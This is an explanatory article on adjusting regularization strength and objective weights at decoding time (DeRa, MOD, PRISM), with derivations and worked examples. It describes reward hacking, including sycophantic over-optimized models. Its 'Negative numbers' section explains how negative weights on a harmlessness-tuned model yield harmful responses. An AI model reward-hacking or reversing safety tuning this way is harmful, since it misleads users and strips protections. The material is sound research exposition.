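# Adjusting alignment strength and objective weights at decoding time

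## What are alignment strength and objective weights?

The language models behind chatbots and writing assistants have usually gone through preference tuning. Developers take a model that can already follow instructions and train it further so that its responses score higher on some measure of what people want. Alignment strength is how far this tuning may move the model from its starting point. Developers control it through a number, β, which sets the weight of a penalty on moving away. When people want several things at once, such as responses that are both helpful and harmless, developers also choose objective weights, which are numbers that set how much each goal counts.

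Developers usually fix both settings before training, so the finished model offers only one compromise between them. Some methods change that compromise while the model generates text (at "decoding time") by combining the predictions of existing models. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adjusts β this way, and *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the weights. Both methods rely on the same formula from the theory of preference tuning.

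### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the response so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With three possible tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

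The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is sampling, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end of the response. (Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time instead of drawing at random.) The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

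The letter π stands for the model, treated as a probability distribution over responses. People judge whole responses, but the model generates them token by token, which matters a lot for adjusting a model during generation.

### Reference models and reward models

A newly pretrained model only continues text. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer questions by training it on examples of good responses. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference model, π_ref, which is the starting point for preference tuning and the baseline for measuring how much the model changes.

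Good example responses are expensive because experts have to write them. It is cheaper to show people several responses to the same prompt and ask which is best. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) had people pick the best of four responses, after finding in early experiments that absolute scores were inconsistent. Researchers use these choices to train a reward model, typically a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward r(x,y).

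The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to relate rewards to choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.73 when y₁'s reward is higher by 1, and 0.88 when it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

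A reward model never matches human preferences perfectly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. On summaries of news articles, which it had not been trained on, their larger model agreed with human labelers 66.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the labelers agreed with one another. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Some tasks, such as mathematics problems with a known answer, don't need a reward model because a simple check can supply the reward.

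### The training objective and its optimum

In the reinforcement-learning form of preference tuning, the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, PPO) changes the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The standard objective is to find the π that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over the training prompts and over responses sampled from π. The KL divergence measures how far π is from the reference model. For a single prompt, it equals Σ π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), summed over all responses y, and training averages it over prompts. It is zero when the two models' distributions are identical and large when π puts much probability on responses that the reference model rarely produces. Most implementations still use this penalty, according to the current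 edition (September 2026) of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025).

The regularization strength β controls the trade-off between gaining reward and staying near π_ref. A smaller β lets the model move further from π_ref to gain reward, so stronger alignment means a smaller β, which is easy to get backwards. The value of β also means little without the scale of the reward, because doubling both β and every reward leaves the best solution unchanged.

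That best solution has an exact form:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

To get the aligned model's probability for a response, the reference model's probability is multiplied by exp(r(x,y)/β), a factor that grows with the reward, and grows faster when β is small. The product is then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the aligned model does too, however high the reward.

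The proof starts by writing the objective for a given prompt as −β times the average, under π, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β. By the definition of π\*, the last two terms equal −log π\*(y|x) − log Z(x), so the objective is −β · KL(π ‖ π\*) + β · log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, at π = π\*.

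Computing π\* exactly is infeasible for a real language model because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and continuations of 24 tokens, which allows about 10¹¹³ responses. Training instead adjusts the network's parameters to bring the model close to π\*, so the aligned model is an approximation. How close it comes depends on the training. On a task with a known reward, the same team estimated the optimum by sampling and found a significant gap after training on two million continuations, though longer training largely closed it.

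### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the response with the highest reward is the least likely. At β = 1 the products are 0.6 · e⁰ = 0.60, 0.3 · e¹ ≈ 0.82 and 0.1 · e² ≈ 0.74. They sum to Z ≈ 2.15, and dividing by Z gives the optimal probabilities 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Other values of β give the following optima.

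| β | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Halving β squares the factor exp(r/β). For the response with reward 2, the factor rises from about 7.4 at β = 1 to about 55 at β = 0.5, and the response's probability rises from a third to two thirds. As β falls, each additional unit of reward also requires more divergence. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 increases average reward by 0.52 and divergence by 0.76, while lowering it further to 0.1 increases reward by 0.41 and divergence by 1.24.

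At β = 1, the optimum scores higher on the objective than two alternatives. Keeping the reference model scores 0.50, and always giving the response with reward 2 scores 2 − 2.30 = −0.30. The optimum scores 1.06 − 0.30, or about 0.77 with unrounded terms, which equals β · log Z, as expected from the proof.

### Tuning without a separate reward model

The closed form also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

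r(x,y) = β · log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

so that a tuned model and its reference model together contain the reward, up to an amount that is the same for every response to a prompt. In the example at β = 1, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.23 for the response with reward 2 and about −0.77 for the response with reward 0. The difference is 2, exactly the difference between the rewards.

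Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method on this step. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and in that difference the unknown log Z(x) cancels. What is left is a formula for human choices in terms of the language model itself:

σ( β · log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β · log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) )

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits this formula to the recorded choices, much as one would train a classifier. It needs no separate reward model and does not sample from the language model during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as effective as tuning with PPO. The formula still includes the regularization strength, which developers must choose before training begins.

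### Over-optimization

β could be very small if the reward measured quality perfectly. But the reward model is only a proxy, reliable on the kind of text for which it has human judgments and unreliable elsewhere. Suppose that the response with reward 2 in the example is actually a long, flattering answer that the reward model scores too highly. The error hardly matters at β = 10, but at β = 0.1 the model gives that answer every time. This is over-optimization, also called reward hacking, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model does earn more reward on new prompts too, but the higher reward no longer reflects better quality.

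In early experiments at OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues tuned GPT-2 models to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Without the KL penalty, the output collapsed into strings of cheerful words, such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". With the penalty, the text remained readable, but the further they let the model move from the reference, the higher the reward and the less natural the samples. The penalty keeps text fluent and close to the reference model, but it cannot correct a wrong reward. When a bug at the same lab reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, the model learned to write the worst possible continuations in fluent English.

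Stiennon and colleagues then measured the decline with human judges. They tuned summarizers against one reward model at a range of values of β and asked people to compare the results with summaries that the Reddit users had written. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse even though the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The summarizers were small by present standards and the reward model was an early version, but the problem persists. Lambert treats over-optimization as unavoidable whenever the reward is itself a learned model, and in the same context cites an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic.

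The best β lies somewhere between too much movement and too little, and theory does not give its value, which depends on the reward model, the task and the scale of the rewards. The same β can also produce different amounts of movement. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs differing only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence. The usual procedure is to train a model at each of several values, compare them, and keep the best.

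### Several rewards, and the cost of trying settings

A single reward contains an implicit compromise between objectives, because whoever compared the responses had to weigh, for example, accuracy against brevity. Using a separate reward for each objective and weighting them makes the compromise explicit. Given rewards r₁ to r_M and weights w₁ to w_M that sum to one, the combined reward w₁r₁ + … + w_M r_M replaces r in the optimization objective and its closed-form solution.

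Suppose the rewards 0, 1 and 2 in the example measure helpfulness, and a second reward for harmlessness gives the same responses 2, 1 and 0. With equal weights, every response has a combined reward of 1, so the optimum is the reference model itself for any β. With weights of 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.25 for harmlessness, the combined rewards are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the optimal probabilities at β = 1 are about 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. Tuning for helpfulness alone at β = 2 would give the same probabilities. So when objectives conflict, changing their weights can also change how far the model moves from the reference model.

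Shi and colleagues describe two ways to train for a weighted combination: MORLHF, which runs PPO on the combined reward, and MODPO, a counterpart built on DPO. Each run yields a model for one set of weights. Training makes thousands of small updates to the parameters, all using the chosen β and w, and the finished network has no separate setting for either value. Changing β or w therefore requires another training run.

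Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days on 2020 hardware to tune one model of 6.7 billion parameters with reinforcement learning. Tuning it separately for five values of β would have taken about 1,600. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives make 11 combinations and three make 66, and trying each of the 66 at five values of β takes 330 runs. Shi and colleagues point out that there are often fewer than five objectives, so tuning one model for each is feasible, but there is no limit to the weightings that different users might want. The optima for all these settings are closely related, because β and w appear in the closed form only as multipliers of the rewards in the exponent, while the rewards and the reference model stay the same.

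## How can one aligned model imitate other regularization strengths?

Suppose a developer has a reference model and an aligned model tuned at β = 0.1, and wants to see how a model tuned at β = 0.05 would respond. The developer can recover the rewards from the two models' probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt, and so can calculate the new model's probabilities without training it.

Decoding-time realignment (DeRa), the method of Liu and colleagues, does this calculation during text generation. Its single setting, the realignment parameter λ, changes the regularization strength from β to β/λ. The developer in the example would choose λ = 2.

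### Deriving the formula

Let π_β be the optimal model at strength β. Dividing the earlier formula for the reward by β gives

r(x,y)/β = log(π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + log Z(x)

The two models supply the first term on the right, but log Z(x) remains unknown.

At strength β/λ, the exponent in the closed form is r divided by β/λ, which equals λ · r/β:

π_β/λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(λ · r(x,y)/β) / Z_λ(x)

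Here Z_λ(x) is the value of Z(x) at the new strength. Substituting the expression for r/β turns the exponential into

exp(λ · r(x,y)/β) = (π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^λ · Z(x)^λ

The factor Z(x)^λ is the same for every response. It therefore multiplies every numerator and also their sum, and the division cancels it. This leaves

π_β/λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^λ / C(x)

where C(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses. Neither the reward nor Z(x) appears any more. The ratio π_β/π_ref measures how much tuning raised or lowered the probability of a response, and λ makes that change larger or smaller.

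We can check this with the earlier three-response example. The two starting models are the reference model and the optimum at β = 1, and λ = 2 should reproduce the optimum at β = 0.5.

| Response | Reference | Aligned, β = 1 | Ratio | Ratio squared | Reference × ratio squared | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Reward 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
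| Reward 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 3.43 | 11.76 | 1.18 | 0.66 |

The last column matches the row for β = 0.5 in the earlier table, although the calculation never used the rewards. Similarly, λ = 0.1 gives the row for β = 10, and λ = 10 gives the row for β = 0.1.

Collecting the powers of π_ref turns the numerator into π_ref^(1−λ) · π_β^λ. Multiplying powers of distributions and rescaling the result gives a geometric mixture, so for a given reference model and reward, the optimal models at all strengths are geometric mixtures of the same two models, π_ref and π_β. The geometric mixture at λ = 0.5 gives the three responses probabilities of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, which is the optimum at β = 2. An ordinary average, which picks one of the two models at random with equal chances for each response, gives 0.44, 0.34 and 0.22, which isn't the optimum for any β.

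### When the aligned model is not the optimum

The derivation assumes that the aligned model is the exact optimum, but trained models only come close. In *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula for image generators and checked it on a tiny model that outputs a single number. Before tuning, 70% of the outputs clustered around −2.5 and 30% around 2.5. They tuned the model at β = 0.3 with a reward equal to a tenth of the output. According to the closed form, tuning should raise the share of the upper cluster to about 70%, and λ = 2 should raise it to about 93%. Samples at several values of λ closely matched the theoretical curves. Ordinary training can therefore come close enough to the optimum for the formula to work, at least when the output is one number and the reward is linear.

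The formula can also be read without assuming that the aligned model is optimal for the intended reward. Any tuned model is the exact optimum for some reward, namely β · log(π_tuned/π_ref), a result that goes back to Rafailov and colleagues. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) use this result to justify mixing models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and had no explicit reward. On this reading, λ adjusts the strength of whatever the model learned. If training left the model with a habit that the intended reward did not favor, such as opening every answer with a compliment, the implied reward includes that habit and a larger λ strengthens it too.

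### Generating one token at a time

The formula still can't be used directly to generate text, because C(x) is another sum over all possible responses. DeRa applies the same formula to the next token instead. For a token v, given the prompt and the response so far, it uses

π̂(v) = π_ref(v) · (π_aligned(v) / π_ref(v))^λ / C

Here C is easy to compute because it is a sum over the vocabulary, which has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Rescaling at every token generally only approximates rescaling once for the whole response, but the two are the same at λ = 0 and λ = 1.

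The per-token formula becomes simpler in terms of logits. Let h_ref(v) and h_aligned(v) be the two models' logits for token v. The softmax function gives

π_ref(v) = exp(h_ref(v)) / S_ref and π_aligned(v) = exp(h_aligned(v)) / S_aligned

where S_ref and S_aligned are sums over the vocabulary. Raising the first to the power 1−λ and the second to the power λ, and multiplying them, gives

π_ref(v)^(1−λ) · π_aligned(v)^λ = exp(λ · h_aligned(v) + (1−λ) · h_ref(v)) / (S_ref^(1−λ) · S_aligned^λ)

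The denominator is the same for every token, so rescaling removes it. What remains is the softmax of the combined logits:

π̂ = softmax[λ · h_aligned + (1−λ) · h_ref]

The combined logits can also be written as h_ref + λ · (h_aligned − h_ref), which is the reference model's logits plus λ times the change that tuning made to them.

At each step, the sampling loop runs both models instead of one, which gives two logits for every token in the vocabulary. It combines each pair using the chosen λ, then applies softmax and draws a token as in ordinary generation.

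Both models always process the same text, including tokens that one of them would rarely produce. Running two models takes roughly twice the time and memory of running one.

Suppose that the response so far is "The results are" and that only three tokens can follow. The logits below are invented.

| Token | Reference logit | Aligned logit | Change from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 3 | 2 | −1 |
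| promising | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| stellar | −3 | −0.5 | +2.5 |

At λ = 2, the logits are 3 + 2 · (−1) = 1 for "good", 2 + 2 · 1 = 4 for "promising" and −3 + 2 · 2.5 = 2 for "stellar". Exponentiating them gives 2.7, 54.6 and 7.4. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives the probabilities in the last row below.

| λ | Combined logits | good | promising | stellar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2, −3 | 0.730 | 0.268 | 0.002 |
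| 0.5 | 2.5, 2.5, −1.75 | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 2, 3, −0.5 | 0.263 | 0.715 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 2 | 0.042 | 0.844 | 0.114 |

Someone who downloads a published pair of models can double or halve the regularization strength without knowing the value of β the developers used. That value is needed only to express the new strength as an absolute number, such as 0.05, rather than as half the original strength.

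The name is accurate, however, only if the reference model is the one that preference tuning started from. Liu and colleagues note that other models, such as a pretrained one, can be used instead. With a pretrained model, the difference in logits also includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning, so λ scales the effects of fine-tuning and preference tuning together. With either reference model, λ = 1 gives the aligned model.

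### What different values of λ mean

At λ = 0, the strength β/λ is infinite and the result is the reference model. At λ = 1, the strength is β and the result is the aligned model. Liu and colleagues state that the strength at λ = 1 is 1, but their formula gives β, which was 0.1 in most of their experiments. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the method to image generators, gives the correct strength.

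Values of λ between 0 and 1 correspond to a larger β and weaker alignment. Here the combined logits interpolate between the two models' logits, and the relative odds of any two tokens lie between the odds the two models give them. This is the safer range because λ shrinks any errors in the aligned model along with the intended changes.

Values of λ above 1 correspond to a smaller β than the one used in training. This is extrapolation, because the result lies outside the range between the two models. Liu and colleagues tried values up to 10. For exact optima, extrapolation is as accurate as interpolation, and the check with three responses was an extrapolation. With trained models, however, λ multiplies the errors. Suppose training left the aligned model's logit for some token too high by 1. This error multiplies the token's odds by about 1.6 at λ = 0.5 and by about 148 at λ = 5.

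A large λ is most likely to distort the probabilities of rare tokens. In the example, "stellar" is unlikely under both models, but tuning increased its logit more than any other, so its probability would be 0.92 at λ = 5. That would be right if using the word really raised the reward so much, and a model retrained at β/5 might then choose it just as often. If the logit increase was an accident of training, the retrained model would behave differently. The logits alone aren't enough to tell which is the case.

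Even a perfect imitation of a model with a very small β would inherit that model's over-optimization. In image generation, Manujith and colleagues found that moderate values of λ above 1 still approximated less regularized models, but larger values made the images worse, with artifacts like those of reward hacking. Their generator removes noise in small steps, each drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. They warn that for λ above 1, the formula for the mixed distribution's variance can give a negative value. At λ = 2, for example, this happens if the aligned model's variance is more than twice the reference model's. It cannot happen when the two variances are equal, as their main theorem assumes, so over-optimization seems the likelier cause of the bad images. Text generation doesn't have this problem, because softmax gives valid probabilities for any logits.

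A negative λ gives a negative strength, which makes no sense as the weight of a penalty, but the formula still produces the optimal distribution for the opposite reward, −r, at strength β/|λ|. With the three responses, λ = −1 lowers the probability of the response with reward 2 from 0.10 to about 0.02 and raises that of the response with reward 0 from 0.60 to 0.83. For a model tuned to be helpful, a negative λ would favor unhelpful answers.

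It can be useful when people sometimes want less of the tuned behavior. Zhu and colleagues took reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and fine-tuned an added layer on short solutions, so that λ = 0 gave slow thinking and λ = 1 fast thinking. Raising λ shortened the reasoning and reduced accuracy, with most of the change in length near λ = 0.5. Negative values could make the models reason for longer than the originals. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems by nearly 4% on average over the original model. The gain depended on what the tuning had taught, since shorter answers had reduced accuracy and moving in the opposite direction could raise it.

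### How λ differs from temperature

Most text generators already have a temperature setting, T, which divides every logit by T before softmax. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and a temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities. Zhu and colleagues compare λ to temperature, and the two may feel alike to a user because both can be changed smoothly at any time. However, lowering the temperature uses one model's logits to strengthen tokens that were already likely, while raising λ uses the difference between two models to strengthen tokens that tuning made more likely.

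In the example, lowering the temperature and raising λ change the probability of "stellar" in opposite directions. Sampling from the aligned model at T = 0.5 doubles its logits to 4, 6 and −1, which lowers the probability of "stellar" from 0.022 to 0.001, while setting λ = 2 raises it to 0.114. Both settings make "promising" more likely, so someone who looked only at the top token might take them for the same adjustment. Temperature has no effect on greedy decoding, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. λ can still change the chosen token, which in the example is "good" at λ = 0, "promising" at λ = 1 and "stellar" at λ = 5.

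If the reference model gave every token the same logit, its logits would cancel in the softmax, and λ would act exactly like a temperature of 1/λ on the aligned model. A real reference model's logits are far from uniform, because the model contains most of what the aligned model has learned about grammar and facts.

The temperature T and λ can be used together by dividing the combined logits by T. In their demonstration with a chat model, Liu and colleagues varied λ and kept the temperature at 0.7. Fixing the temperature matters in such comparisons because a change in the text could otherwise come from either setting.

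Papers in this area also call β itself a "temperature", because exp(r/β) has the same form as a physics formula in which temperature divides energy. Some works instead use β for the inverse. In the lecture notes *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, β is an "inverse temperature" that multiplies the reward, so a larger β means weaker regularization.

### Earlier methods that combine logits

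Adding and subtracting logits is older than DeRa, and most earlier methods did it for other reasons. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracted the log-probabilities of a small "amateur" model from those of a large "expert" to avoid repetitive or incoherent text. This ranks tokens as DeRa would at a very large λ, with the expert as the aligned model and the amateur as the reference. Classifier-free guidance, which came from image generation, needs only one model. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) ran a language model with and without the prompt and extrapolated from the logits without the prompt past those with it, so that the text would follow the prompt more closely. The arithmetic is the same as DeRa's, with a guidance strength γ in place of λ. At γ = 1.5, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy at predicting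 the last word of a passage rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. More recently, *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) added the difference between two small models' logits to those of a large one, to remove knowledge that a model making predictions about the past should not have. DeRa adds to these methods a link to the training objective, which gives a particular λ a meaning that one can test by retraining.

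The older methods had the same problem with rare tokens. Li and colleagues describe a case in which the token "NetMessage" received the highest score, although the expert gave it a probability of only 3 in a billion, because the amateur's probability was tens of thousands of times smaller still. They therefore excluded every token whose probability under the expert was less than a tenth of the top token's. Applied to the aligned model in the example, this rule would exclude every token with a probability below 0.07, including "stellar" at 0.022, however large λ was. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), which added a similar cut-off to classifier-free guidance, reports that it works well in practice but departs from the method's probabilistic interpretation. With DeRa, a cut-off would make extrapolated text safer to read, but it would also hide cases in which a model retrained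 at the smaller β would have used the rare token.

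## How can several objectives be weighted during decoding?

Suppose a developer has tuned two models from the same reference model, one to be helpful and one to be harmless, both at strength β. A user wants helpfulness to count for 0.75 and harmlessness for 0.25. Multi-objective decoding (MOD), from Shi and colleagues, combines the two models' next-token predictions instead of training a new model for those weights. Its derivation uses the same step as DeRa's, with one term for each model.

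### Deriving the product formula

Let π_i be the optimal model for reward r_i at strength β. As before, the model and its reference together contain the reward:

r_i(x,y)/β = log(π_i(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + log Z_i(x)

Multiplying each of these equations by its weight w_i and adding them up gives the combined reward divided by β on the left. That is the exponent in the closed form, so the optimum for the combined reward is

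π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · Π (π_i(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^w_i / C(x)

where Π multiplies over the objectives. The factors Z_i(x)^w_i cancel as before.

The powers of π_ref in this formula add up to 1 − Σw_i. When the weights sum to one, the exponent is zero and the reference model drops out:

π_w(y|x) = Π π_i(y|x)^w_i / C(x)

Each tuned model contains the reference model as a factor. When the weights sum to one, the product contains that factor exactly once, so the developer doesn't need to run the reference model.

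We can check this with the earlier example of three responses, which had helpfulness rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and harmlessness rewards of 2, 1 and 0. To get the table, we raise the probabilities from the two optimal models at β = 1 to powers and multiply the results.

| Rewards (helpful, harmless) | Helpful model | Harmless model | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.75 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
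| 1, 1 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 2, 0 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The last column shows the optimum computed directly from the rewards. With equal weights, the product correctly equals the reference model, although the calculation didn't use that model.

### Combining next-token probabilities

Like DeRa, MOD applies the formula to the next token rather than to the whole response. It does this by taking the softmax of the weighted sum of the models' logits, Σ w_i · h_i.

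Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest, the response so far is "You should", and the next token can only be "spray", "wait" or "call". In this made-up example, the helpful model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the harmless model gives them 0.02, 0.48 and 0.50. With equal weights, each token's score is the square root of the product of its two probabilities, so the scores are 0.110, 0.410 and 0.158. Dividing each score by their sum, 0.678, gives the third row of the table.

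| Distribution | spray | wait | call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful model | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.050 |
| Harmless model | 0.020 | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| Product, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.162 | 0.605 | 0.233 |
| Arithmetic average, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.310 | 0.415 | 0.275 |
| Product, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.502 | 0.424 | 0.074 |
| Arithmetic average, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.542 | 0.363 | 0.095 |

An arithmetic average amounts to picking one of the models at random for each token, so a token can be likely even if only one model gives it a high probability. In the product, a low probability from either model lowers the token's probability. "Wait" is the only token that is fairly likely under both models, and with equal weights the product gives it a higher probability than either model does, which an average can never do.

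In the product, a probability close to zero from one model almost rules a word out. If the harmless model gave "spray" only 0.0001, the product with equal weights would give it about 0.013, while the average would still give it 0.30. This effect weakens as the model's weight falls. If harmlessness had a weight of 0.1, the product would give "spray" about 0.37. With a small weight on harmlessness, the mixture may therefore still produce what the harmless model almost never does.

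The average also isn't optimal for the combined reward. For the three responses above, averaging the two models equally gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. The combined reward is the same as the reference model's, but the KL divergence from that model is 0.03, so the average scores lower than the reference model once the KL penalty is subtracted.

### Strength and weights in one formula

The weights don't have to sum to one. In an appendix to the DeRa paper, Liu and colleagues derive the general case for any set of numbers λ_i, one for each reward:

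π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^(1−Σλ_i) · Π π_i(y|x)^λ_i / C(x)

The combined logits are h_ref + Σ λ_i · (h_i − h_ref), where h_ref is the reference model's logits, h_i is the logits of the model tuned for objective i, and λ_i is that objective's weight. This formula is DeRa when there is only one tuned model, and MOD when the weights sum to one.

Let Λ be the sum of the λ_i, and let w_i = λ_i/Λ be the share of each. The exponent in the closed form is then

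Σ λ_i · r_i/β = (Σ w_i · r_i) / (β/Λ)

which is the exponent for weights w_i at strength β/Λ. The sum of the λ_i thus sets the regularization strength and their proportions set the objective weights. A developer can adjust the two separately by choosing w and Λ and multiplying them.

The next table applies this to the wasps' nest, with a reference model that gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20.

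| λ helpful | λ harmless | Objective weights | Strength | spray | wait | call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | infinite | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2β | 0.223 | 0.558 | 0.219 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | β | 0.162 | 0.605 | 0.233 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | β/2 | 0.080 | 0.671 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | β | 0.502 | 0.424 | 0.074 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.1 | β/2 | 0.684 | 0.294 | 0.022 |

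Setting both numbers to 1 adds both models' changes in full, but it also halves the regularization strength, so it is an extrapolation with the same risks as λ = 2 in DeRa. MOD keeps the strength at β whatever the weights, so it applies only part of the change each model learned in training. If the two numbers don't sum to 1, the calculation also needs the reference model, which means running one more model.

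The same formula appears in image generation. Manujith and colleagues prove it for several rewards. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) argues that their method discards terms whose effect is hard to measure. It instead defines the reward and the penalty for each denoising step, and claims that fusing the single-objective models then adds no approximation error.

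#### Negative numbers

Some of the λ_i can be negative. With weights 2 and −1, the combined reward is 2r₁ − r₂, and the mixture favors responses that the second reward penalizes. When Shi and colleagues combined a helpfulness model with a harmlessness model and lowered the harmlessness weight from 0 to −4, the responses scored steadily worse on harmlessness, although neither model had been tuned to be harmful. A model tuned for harmlessness therefore contains information that can be used to produce harmful responses, and publishing it together with other models from the same family can let others do this.

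PRISM, the method in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), trains one "positive" model for each reward and a single "negative" model that learns to fail on any of them. The mixture raises the negative model to the power −γ, which pushes the text away from that model's failures. The positive models' exponents add up to 1 + γ, so all the exponents again sum to one and the reference model drops out. Unlike MOD, PRISM also uses the mixture during training, both to generate the responses that the models learn from and to replace the reference model at each iteration.

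Liang and colleagues tested the weights on requests that require a model to call software tools. They tried only three settings, each of which gave one objective (correctness, format or length of reasoning) a weight of 0.55, the other two 0.25 each, and the negative model −0.05. Each objective did best when it had the largest weight, but the effect could be small. With the largest weight on correctness, the model got 31.53% of the requests right, compared with 31.09% in their main results for the same part of the benchmark.

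### Models tuned at different strengths

So far, every model had the same β. Published models often don't, and then the exponents need a correction. Suppose model i was the optimum at strength β_i, and the target is weights w_i at strength β'. The reward is now r_i = β_i · log(π_i/π_ref) plus a constant, and dividing the combined reward by β' gives

Σ w_i · r_i/β' = Σ (w_i · β_i/β') · log(π_i/π_ref) + constant

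The correct exponent for model i is therefore w_i · β_i/β', and the exponent for π_ref is one minus the sum of the others. Choosing β' = Σ w_i · β_i makes the exponent for π_ref zero, so the reference model drops out of the formula again.

Suppose a helpful model was tuned with a penalty strength of 0.1 and a harmless model with 0.05. Exponents of 0.5 and 0.5 give a combined reward term of 0.5 · r₁/0.1 + 0.5 · r₂/0.05 = 5r₁ + 10r₂, so harmlessness counts twice as much as helpfulness. Equal weights require exponents of 2/3 and 1/3, which multiply both rewards by 6.67 and give a combined penalty strength of 0.075. The model tuned with the weaker penalty gets the smaller exponent because it has already moved further for each unit of reward.

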